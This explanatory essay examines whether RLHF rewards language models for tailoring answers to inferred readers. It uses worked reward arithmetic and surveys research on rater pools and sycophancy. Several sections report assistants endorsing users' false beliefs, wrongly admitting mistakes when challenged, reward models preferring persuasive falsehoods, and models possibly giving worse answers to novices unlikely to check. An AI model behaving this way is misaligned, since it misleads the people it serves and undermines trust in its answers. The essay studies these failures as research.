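# Does training on human feedback teach language models to fit their answers to the reader, and does that create unintended skills?

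## The claim and the training behind it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. They often give different people different answers to the same question. A child might type "how does a shot stop me getting sick?" and a doctor might type "by what mechanism does vaccination confer durable immunity?" A good assistant would tell the child that the shot shows the body a harmless bit of the germ, so it can recognise the real germ later and fight it off quickly. It would tell the doctor about antigen presentation, T-cell help, and the resulting long-lived plasma cells and memory B cells. Neither of them mentioned an age or profession, so the difference between the answers depends on what their wording revealed.

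A *cue* is anything in a prompt (the text a user sends) that carries information about its author. *Audience adaptation* is a change in the style, content or quality of an answer caused by what the model infers about the reader. Chen, Wu and colleagues note in *What Kind of User Are You?* that chatbots seem to customise their output in response to cues about identity. One possible reason is that developers tune these models on human judgements of their answers. If a child and a doctor prefer different answers, that tuning may reward a model for working out which of them is asking. A model that has become good at inferring things about its users might also be able to identify who wrote an anonymous letter, a skill nobody set out to teach it.

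### How a model learns to answer

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. A model that has gone through only this stage is a *base model*, and it continues the text it is given. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the rights of plant breeders. Given the child's question about the shot, a base model might well produce a second child's question, or a parent's reply on a forum.

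The next stage is tuning on examples, also known as instruction fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers, still token by token. This teaches the model to answer prompts. The model could already learn to adapt to its audience at this stage. If the example answers to childish prompts use plain words, the model can learn that pattern by imitation, without human ratings.

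Human feedback comes after that. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a *rater* picks the better one. The rater may not be the person who wrote the prompt. With the vaccine question, an adult contractor might read a child's message and guess which answer would suit the child, or might pick the answer they prefer themselves. Much of what follows depends on whether raters choose for the reader or for themselves.

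Having people score every answer a model produces in training would be too slow and expensive, so the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, on the raters' choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which replaces the raters' judgement from then on. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model being tuned writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and the result is a *tuned model*. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other tuning, answered the prompt about 2006 in two sentences, giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

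Lambert stresses that example-based tuning pushes the model towards particular words, while RLHF works on whole responses and signals only that one response was better than another. The model can therefore reach a high score by any method that works, and guessing who is reading could be one. Lambert also describes the reward as at best a proxy for what developers want, so they have to limit the optimisation. If it goes too far, the model gets better at scoring without getting better at answering.

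Some developers now depart from this sequence by skipping the separate reward model and training directly on the raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimisation. Many developers also add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for correct answers to problems that can be checked, such as those in mathematics or programming. The same proof passes the check whether a child or a professor asked for it, so this stage does little directly to train the model to fit its answers to the reader. Because RLHF is now one part of a larger process, a skill found in a finished model could have come from any part of it.

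### Three links

The claim that human feedback teaches models to read their readers, with unplanned results, has three links:

1. The reward pays for fitting the answer to the reader.
2. The model therefore gets better at inferring the reader from cues.
3. The inference then serves tasks nobody planned, such as *author inference*, which means working out an author's traits or identity from a text.

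Any of these can fail while the other two are sound.

In an appendix on style, Lambert explains that RLHF makes answers longer because average users often like long, complete answers, and developers train models to match the average preferences of many raters, even though some users would rather have something short. He compares how two versions of Tülu 3 70B answer the question "What is RLHF?" The version tuned only on examples wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version that also had preference training gave similar information at greater length, with numbered lists and bold headings. If that is mainly what raters reward, then training produces one house style for everyone, whether the reader is a child or a doctor. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* similarly criticizes standard RLHF for using a single reward model for the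 entire user population, which assumes that everyone wants the same thing.

Both objections have merit, but neither rules out a reward for fitting the reader. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. If raters tend to choose plain words whenever a prompt sounds like a child's, the average preference varies with cues in the prompt, and a single reward model can learn that pattern. It cannot reward fit to a preference that leaves no trace in the prompt, so two doctors who phrase a question identically will get the same answer even if one of them hates bullet points.

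Even if the reward favors answers that fit the reader, training might not make the model any better at inferring who the reader is. The model could get most of the benefit by echoing the user's vocabulary and sentence length, which requires no such inference. It could also ask users about themselves. Or it might already have been good enough at inference, in which case the reward only teaches it to use that ability.

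It is a further leap to say that this training also creates skill at unplanned tasks. Telling a child from a doctor takes only a coarse guess, while naming the author of an anonymous letter takes a much finer one and some familiarity with that author's other writing. Practice at the coarse guess might not help with the fine one. Models do have some of the broader skill. *Language Models Model Us*, a write-up from a research training programme in AI safety, reports that gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, could accurately infer demographic facts about essay writers from the text alone. But gpt-3.5-turbo had gone through both pretraining and tuning, so this result shows that the model has the skill but not where the skill came from.

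Transluce, a research laboratory that studies the inner workings of AI systems, states the first two links clearly. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that RLHF trains models to produce responses that people judge highly, and that this "naturally leads LMs [language models] to form user models". A *user model* is the information about the user that a language model holds in its internal activations (the numbers it computes while it processes a text) and that affects its answers. The reasoning is plausible, but Choi and colleagues assert it in their introduction without an experiment or citation to support it. Their experiments test whether one can read a user model from the activations and edit it to change the language model's behaviour. Success would not show whether RLHF created the user model or whether it existed before RLHF.

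The main alternative explanation is that predicting text already rewards a model for inferring who the author is, because a nurse and a teenager will finish the same sentence differently. On this view, the model learns this skill in pretraining, and human feedback at most changes how the model uses it.

### What changes in the answer

Audience adaptation takes several forms that deserve different reactions. The mildest is a change of style, where a child and a doctor get the same facts in different words. A model can also change the content and give them different facts. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate against the euro, as if the user were French. That is usually what the user wanted, though an American on holiday might have wanted a different rate.

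The worrying kind of change is in quality, where one user gets a correct, careful answer and another gets a worse one. Choi and colleagues mention incorrect coding advice to a novice programmer, and the possibility that a model that tracks what users know will give wrong answers to people unlikely to check them. *Sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, changes the content of an answer in a way that lowers its quality.

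The boundaries are not always clear. An explanation for a child might leave out memory B cells, and whether that counts as simpler wording or less content is a matter of taste. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. The child would presumably endorse plain words, but nobody would endorse getting a less accurate answer because they sounded young.

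The reader's traits are also easily confused with the persona the model adopts. If a user asks for a story in the voice of a pirate, the answer changes a great deal, but the change is in who is speaking, and the model may have inferred nothing about the user beyond a liking for pirates. Traits and persona are easy to distinguish in this example but much harder to distinguish in ordinary conversation. A model that answers slang with slang might have inferred a young, relaxed reader and chosen its words accordingly. It might also have become casual because casual text tends to follow casual text, the sort of pattern a model learns in pretraining. Matching tone is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred anything about its reader. The euro answer is better evidence, since the word "euro" appeared nowhere in the prompt.

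### What developers ask for

Some adaptation is deliberate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its October 2025 edition includes instructions called guidelines, which context can override without an explicit request from the user. That context may be a cue in the conversation, background knowledge or the user's history. One guideline is to use a professional tone. If a user opens with "Hello", the approved reply is a polite offer of help, and "Yo! What's up?" counts as a violation. If a user opens with "yooooooooo", the casual reply is approved and the polite offer is a violation because it is too formal. OpenAI also wants the assistant to keep "each unique audience" in mind, match a user's excitement over good news, and ask questions that help it tailor the conversation to the user's interests and goals. These questions matter for the claim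 because a model that asks has less need to infer.

OpenAI also limits personalisation in its consumer products, where it must not override anything above the guideline tier unless the law requires it. The assistant should also avoid unprompted personal remarks, such as complimenting a user's style when they ask about the weather. This guideline covers what the assistant mentions, so a model could follow it and still shape its answer around a guess about the user. The user would see only one answer and have nothing to compare it with. This is in some tension with a March 2026 post in which OpenAI argued that fairness requires people to understand how and why AI treats them as it does.

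OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the guidance on tone in either revision. The December revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which call for different content as well as a different manner. Here too the model doesn't always have to guess, because the Spec allows OpenAI to send it a message with rules that depend on the user's age.

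Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also published a description of intended behaviour, but such documents differ in scope, format and terminology, according to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*. OpenAI's wording shows only what OpenAI wants.

These written wishes can reach a model through the raters. When OpenAI (2024) published its first draft of the Spec, it intended the document as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who produce data for RLHF, though it had not yet used the draft in that form. If a company tells its raters to prefer answers that suit the audience, training rewards fit deliberately, not just because raters happen to like it. The wishes can also reach a model without going through raters. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models, had become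 "better at adapting its tone contextually". The company described this as an update to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. Some of the adaptation that ChatGPT's users notice may therefore come from these instructions, without a new round of human feedback.

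## When the reward pays for fitting the reader

Training the reward model and tuning the language model against it both follow standard formulas. Applying these formulas to a small example with invented numbers shows when a good guess about the reader raises the score and when it doesn't.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952, which treats a choice between two answers as a noisy comparison of two hidden scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B to the same prompt, the chance that a rater picks A is

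> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if raters pick A with probability p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that only differences count, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore use the scores to rank two answers to a child's question, but not to tell whether the child is served as well as the doctor.

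In the second step the developer trains the model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the model it started as, usually the one tuned on examples. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times a measure of drift (the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new answer probabilities from the old ones). A small β makes drifting cheap. The best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing answers, has a simple form:

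> P(answer | prompt) = P₀(answer | prompt) × exp(r(prompt, answer) / β) / Z

P₀ is the starting model's probability, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Neither formula mentions the reader. To bring readers in, suppose they come in types with different tastes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets up a population like this and gives each type its own Bradley-Terry rewards. An ordinary reward model never learns the type. If readers rate the answers to their own prompts, it sees an average over types, weighted by how probable each type is given the prompt:

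> P(A beats B | prompt) = sum over types of P(type | prompt) × P(A beats B | type, prompt)

If the types want different answers, the best answer depends on P(type | prompt), which is a guess about who is asking. A policy that maximises the reward will behave as if it had guessed well, even if it has only learned a shortcut such as giving plain answers to misspelled prompts.

### Novices and experts

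Suppose half the readers are novices, who prefer a plain answer to a technical one 80% of the time, and half are experts, who prefer the technical one 80% of the time. Each reader rates the answers to their own prompt. The prompt contains a cue that points to the right type with probability q, and the policy follows it, so anyone who sounds like a novice gets the plain answer. When the cue is right, the reader prefers what they got 80% of the time. When it is wrong, they prefer it 20% of the time. Against the other answer, the policy wins this share of comparisons:

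> 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

At q = 0.5 the cue is no better than chance, and the policy wins 50% of the time, as it would if it ignored the cue. At q = 0.9 it wins 74%. Each ten-point increase in the cue's accuracy raises the win rate by six points. The maximum is 80%, because novices sometimes pick the technical answer even when the cue identifies them correctly.

The gain depends on how strongly tastes differ. If each type preferred its own kind of answer only 55% of the time, the formula would be 0.45 + 0.1q, and a cue that is right nine times in ten would add four points instead of 24.

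A 74% preference for the plain answer when the prompt sounds like a novice's corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05, in that answer's favour. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the best policy at β = 1 gives novice-sounding prompts the plain answer 74% of the time, matching the ratings. At β = 0.25, dividing by β quadruples the gap, and the best policy gives the plain answer about 98.5% of the time, far more often than readers preferred it.

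*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the tuned model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the starting model has no preference between the answers. With no penalty (β = 0), the model would always give the answer preferred by a 51% majority. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the loss is greatest for groups that are scarce in the preference data. Real settings can be close to this extreme. OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). At that value, if the starting model had no preference and training reached the optimum, the model would give an answer preferred by 51% of raters 88% of the time. In practice training stops after a limited number of steps, so the 88% figure shows the direction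 of the effect and is not a prediction.

The starting model matters as well. If it gives novice-sounding prompts the plain answer only 10% of the time, the same reward gap raises that to 24% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.25. If it never gives the plain answer, no reward will change that, because the formula multiplies by the starting probability, which is zero. An even start is also unusual. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two fairly small open models, the starting model's preference between the two answers was usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length, since each additional token lowers an answer's probability. How much adaptation RLHF adds therefore depends heavily on what the model has already learned from pretraining and example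 answers.

The incentive to fit the reader is weaker when most readers are of one type, even if readers' tastes differ and the cue is informative. If 90% of readers are novices and the cue is right 80% of the time, 69% of the people who sound like experts are novices. The plain answer is then still more likely to win whether a reader sounds like a novice or an expert, so a policy that always picks the answer more likely to win would ignore the cue.

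The other is a compromise answer, such as a plain explanation with a technical paragraph at the end. Suppose readers of each type prefer their favourite to the compromise 70% of the time, the compromise to the other type's favourite 80% of the time, and their own favourite to the other type's 90% of the time. With no cue, the compromise beats either specialised answer 55% of the time. The plain answer overtakes it only when the prompt makes the reader more than 60% likely to be a novice. This may be part of why models write long answers with something for everybody, since such answers score well with a mixed audience without the model having to guess. Guessing the reader's type earns more reward only where one answer can't serve both types.

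### Changing who rates

So far, the person who asked has also rated the answer. If other people rate the answers, the reward changes even though the readers and their prompts stay the same. In the table, the cue stays at q = 0.9 and the model starts with no preference.

| Who rates | Raters preferring the plain answer, when the prompt sounds like a novice's / an expert's | Plain answers from the best policy at β = 0.25 |
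|---|---|---|
| The person who asked | 74% / 26% | 98.5% / 1.5% |
| Unconnected raters, half novice-like and half expert-like, using their own taste | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Unconnected raters, 80% expert-like, using their own taste | 32% / 32% | 5% / 5% |
| Evenly split raters who judge for the imagined asker half the time | 65% / 35% | 92% / 8% |

If raters are evenly split and judge by their own taste, the model earns no extra reward for using the cue. Half the raters are novice-like however the prompt sounds, so the two groups' preferences cancel out. The cue still predicts readers' different tastes, but the ratings don't reflect this.

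An expert-heavy pool of raters teaches the model to favor technical answers for everyone. The pool prefers the technical answer 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time for every prompt, and at β = 0.25 the trained model gives that answer about 95% of the time. Novices receive it just as often, although they prefer it only 20% of the time. This training still looks successful because the reward goes up and the raters like the result.

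Raters who try to imagine the asker usually fall in between. The last row assumes that they take the cue at face value in half their judgements, choosing as that type of reader would, and use their own taste in the other half. If they took the cue at face value every time, 80% would choose the plain answer for a novice-sounding prompt, more than the 74% of actual askers who want it. The difference arises because these raters ignore the one time in ten that the cue is wrong. The reward then favours answers that suit the raters' stereotype of a novice, even when the asker is an expert who writes like one.

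Who rates the answers affects how much skill the training could produce. When askers rate the answers they get, a model can raise its reward by using any pattern that links a question's wording to the asker's taste, even one too faint for a person to notice. If raters have to imagine the asker instead, using a pattern they miss doesn't raise the reward, so the training encourages the model to read people only about as well as the raters do.

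The reward therefore favors fitting answers to the reader only if readers want different answers, cues in their prompts predict which answer they want, and the ratings at least partly reflect the taste of the person who asked. The arithmetic shows only that human feedback doesn't automatically reward this kind of adaptation. How far real raters' preferences meet these conditions has to be tested empirically.

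### What the reward model cannot see

Prompts rarely contain everything that shapes a reader's taste. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the date, a rater's momentary lapse, and the instructions the rater was following.

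Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

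Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose one unit of usefulness from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain twenty. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but it loses 80% of comparisons because a comparison records which answer someone prefers and not how much they prefer it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. When there is hidden context and comparisons are drawn evenly from all pairs of answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating a randomly chosen alternative. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Borda count and average benefit give the same ranking under some conditions, such as when hidden context adds the same kind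 of random noise to every answer. Differences between kinds of reader don't meet that condition, because they shift novices' and experts' preferences in opposite directions.

A cue in the prompt reveals some of this hidden context. If a student writes that their parents can't help with fees, the reward model can learn to score the grant information highly for that prompt. This is a legitimate use of audience adaptation, since without it the minority gets the answer the majority prefers.

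*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that when the reward model has no cue to the reader's type, disagreement shrinks the gap in reward between the answers. In the worked example, the gap for a novice would be ln 4, or about 1.39, if the reward model could see each reader's type. It is 1.05 with a 90% reliable cue and zero with no cue. A gap of zero could mean that no reader cares which answer they get, or that half strongly want one and half strongly want the other. *PEBS* (2026) similarly objects that pooling raters fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person. In the example, that average rater is indifferent between plain and technical answers, although every reader prefers one or the other.

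Reward models can keep some of this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, then measure the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and answer explain. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness choices alone, but it fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two without telling the model which was which. So the method can detect a hidden difference in what raters were looking for. But this difference was large, known to the researchers in advance, and caused by the raters' instructions, so we can't use the drop to estimate how much novices and experts differ.

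In the version that gives each answer an average score and a spread, comparisons alone also can't determine how large the gaps between averages or the spreads are, because doubling both leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* solves this with two extra labels per answer, which record whether the answer meets a lower and a higher standard of quality. Even then, knowing that readers disagree doesn't identify which kind of reader the model is answering, though it could be a good reason for the model to ask.

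### Where the ratings come from

**Paid raters** can fit almost any row of the table, depending on their instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to infer what the user who wrote each prompt wanted. Roughly 80% of the prompts used for the reward model came from customers, and contractors wrote the rest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that "our labelers are not the users", who may have intended something else. In borderline cases in the final evaluations, labelers were asked which output they would rather receive if they needed help with the task. They had to imagine the user's task but could still rely heavily on their own taste. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree. If educated people like educated-sounding answers, this group is closer to the expert-heavy row, though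 raters of any taste would favour plain words when a prompt asks for a summary "for a second-grade student".

Researchers can also tell raters to judge answers on behalf of a particular reader. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a persona and judged which coding answer served that persona better. They were told to disregard correctness. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), annotators picked the answer that an assigned famous person would prefer, such as Donald Trump on staying safe from COVID-19. They were told to mark down anything that conflicted with the person's ideology, and not to "overthink" whether the person might like to understand the other side. Ratings like these depend strongly on who the reader is, but the reader is a caricature. A model trained on them could learn that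 people never want to hear a view they disagree with, and so become sycophantic.

Paid raters can also be the askers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind HH-RLHF, Anthropic had crowdworkers write their own messages and pick the more helpful and honest of two answers. They judged largely by their own idea of what that meant, which tied the ratings to the asker's taste. But Anthropic selected workers by spot-checking their writing, because it expected people who write well and start interesting discussions to be better judges. If this left few workers who write like children or complete beginners, the model had little chance to learn what such people like.

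**Ratings by users** come closest to the first row, because the people who asked are judging answers to questions they really had. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study this arrangement, which ChatGPT uses when it occasionally shows someone two answers and asks for their favourite. Users know their own needs best, they argue, but have no reason to choose carefully. They give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If a careful rater would prefer an answer with probability p, this user picks it with probability

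> 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

A user with η = 0 chooses between answers at random. In the worked example, average attentiveness of one half would reduce the 74% preference to 62% and the reward gap from 1.05 to 0.49. Careless users therefore increase the amount of data needed, but the better-fitting answer still gets the higher reward. With enough data and a small β, the model would still learn to give that answer most of the time.

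Trying to filter out careless users could change this, however. Cai and Li generate the two answers with models of different strength. Attentive users should favour the stronger model, so the developer treats those who show no such preference as careless and discards their ratings. The main analysis assumes that the stronger model wins equally often with all attentive users. But a novice who carefully chooses the weaker model's simpler answers half the time would look like someone clicking at random, and the filter would discard the disagreement that audience adaptation depends on. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account where the assumption fails, which would help if the groups matched people's tastes.

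Users can also want things that are bad for them. If people prefer to hear that their business plan is brilliant, their ratings reward the model for fitting its answer to the reader, as the formulas describe. OpenAI had this problem with its GPT-4o update in 2025.

People can be inconsistent even when they are trying. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants choose the answer they would rather receive from an assistant that remembers facts about its users. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. The readers in the worked example happen to have the same rate, since someone who independently picks their usual favourite 80% of the time repeats a choice 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that 80% is not too low an estimate of how reliably people choose what they like. *RLHF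 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect no preference at all, because the rater had none until someone asked. The three-day retest fits that argument, since participants repeated 59% of the choices they had first called slight and 74% of those they had called strong. Preferences between two correct answers that differ in style may often be slight.

The developer decides what an **automated grader** rewards. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used an AI model's feedback to train for harmlessness but kept human feedback for helpfulness, where most questions of fit would arise. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) prompts a grader to judge as a technical specialist, an empathetic communicator or an everyday user, among others, and gives the everyday user four times the weight. If a developer used this fixed mixture for every prompt, it would act like a pool of unconnected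 raters and reward one style for everyone. To reward fit, the grader would have to infer from each prompt who was asking, or the developer would have to supply that information.

A grader that infers who is asking already has the skill that the training is supposed to create. Training on its scores could pass that skill on to another model, but this would not explain how the skill first arose. The scores might also reward too much personalization. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether each of a user's known traits was relevant to a prompt, and said yes about 20% of the time. Language models doing the same task judged the traits relevant 40–60% of the time. A developer who trained on such a grader's scores might get a model that brings up irrelevant traits, such as mentioning a user's dog in an answer about tax.

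**Systems that receive information about the user** can reach the 80% ceiling in the worked example, since nobody has to guess the type. *PEBS*, for example, uses a stable identifier for each rater to correct for individual differences. Liu, Shi and Sun describe reward models that take facts about the person as an extra input, so the same answer can score differently for different people. The method in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* infers a new person's preferences from a few of their earlier choices. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) aims to personalise behaviour without knowing who gave which rating.

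These systems should adapt to their audience better than models trained with ordinary RLHF, but they give little support to the claim that RLHF teaches models to infer things about people from their writing. A model that receives a note saying "retired nurse, prefers short answers" earns its reward by using the note, so picking up clues from her writing, such as how she spells "haemorrhage", adds less. Even the systems that infer someone's tastes from earlier choices learn from lists of preferred answers, which is a different task from working out who wrote a paragraph.

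## What raters and reward models have been found to reward

Most of the direct evidence is about agreement, which is a crude way of fitting an answer to the reader and a harmful one when the reader is wrong. If a user writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney", the prompt shows what the user would like to hear, so researchers can check whether raters and reward models favour answers that agree, without having to guess the user's age or job.

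### Agreement in raters' choices

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it or had written it. If the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user asked "Are you sure?"

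To see whether human feedback encouraged this, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers judged answers to their own messages. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the rater's choice:

> P(A beats B) = logistic(sum over features of weight × difference)

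The difference is +1 if A has the feature and B lacks it, −1 if B has it and A lacks it, and 0 otherwise. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted checklist in place of the reward. It predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. But at β = 0.25, a 56% preference would lead a model that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often to give the favoured kind 72% of the time.

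One problem with this analysis is that users are often right, and agreeing with them is then correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to analyze three datasets of human choices. The model gave each claim in a prompt a label such as valid, invalid or contested, then graded how far each answer agreed with the claim, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

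| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more / equally / less | Gap overall | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | 35.5% / 39.6% / 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% / 51.8% / 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% / 69.8% / 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

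Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For example, it was over 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they like agreement in general. They add that raters could have good reasons to reward agreement in a dataset full of valid claims, and the model could still learn a general habit of agreeing.

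The exception is the 23-point gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena. For example, a user might insist that reading a partner's messages is fine and prefer the answer that agrees. The voters in Chatbot Arena were real users, which fits the suspicion that people are poor judges of answers about themselves. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that rewards will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the misconceptions behind the prompt and an independent rater may not. They don't test this, and the table isn't enough to test it, since the three datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and answers.

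### From a biased reward to a changed model

A reward that favours agreement on some prompts won't necessarily make the model more agreeable. Shapira and colleagues work out when it will. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the starting model endorses it. Let M(agree) be the average of exp(r / β) over the answers that endorse the belief, and M(correct) the same average over those that don't. With r, β and Z as in the earlier formula for the best policy, training changes the probability of agreement by

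> p × (1 − p) × (M(agree) − M(correct)) / Z

Agreement therefore rises exactly when M(agree) is larger than M(correct). Suppose the starting model endorses the mistake 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. The best policy then agrees 41% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 0.25. If the starting model were more accurate on the subject and endorsed the mistake only 1% of the time, the best policy would agree just 7% of the time even at β = 0.25. The factor p × (1 − p) keeps this increase small, because the starting model gives few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

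When training pressure is weak (large β), the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers score higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average, so the same reward can reduce sycophancy under light training but increase it under heavy training. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is exceptionally persuasive, scores 2.5. Corrections score higher on average, and at β = 1 a model that initially agreed half the time would agree 44% of the time. At β = 0.25 it would agree 98% of the time, nearly always by giving the persuasive answer.

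They trace the average gap to the log-odds of raters' choices, averaged over pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction. The reward favours correction when this average is negative, which can happen even if raters lean towards the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative.

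Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for flattery, but agreement with the user's mistake scored higher on roughly 30–40%.

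They then tested *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This is close to what picking high scores should produce, but it confirms that the gap in average scores predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor, which had been tuned only on examples.

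Sharma and colleagues had earlier found more mixed results with the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: giving biased feedback on a user's arguments, giving way to a suggested answer, and repeating a user's error about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N selection from up to 32 answers reduced giving way and repeating errors, but biased feedback and repeating errors increased during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning. The researchers also built a comparison reward model by inserting, before each conversation, an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. Selecting with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers, so the ordinary one was failing to select more truthful answers that were available. Some sycophancy was already present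 when reinforcement learning began.

Raters can also reward answers that agree with the user without valuing agreement itself. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write convincing answers in support of each. The Claude 2 reward model scored these answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the user's error, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the false answer in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers who compared the false answers with the explained corrections were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. The misconceptions weren't their own and they couldn't look anything up, so they presumably chose false answers because they were fooled. Training on such choices rewards persuasive writing, but the resulting model may seem to have learned to please a particular user.

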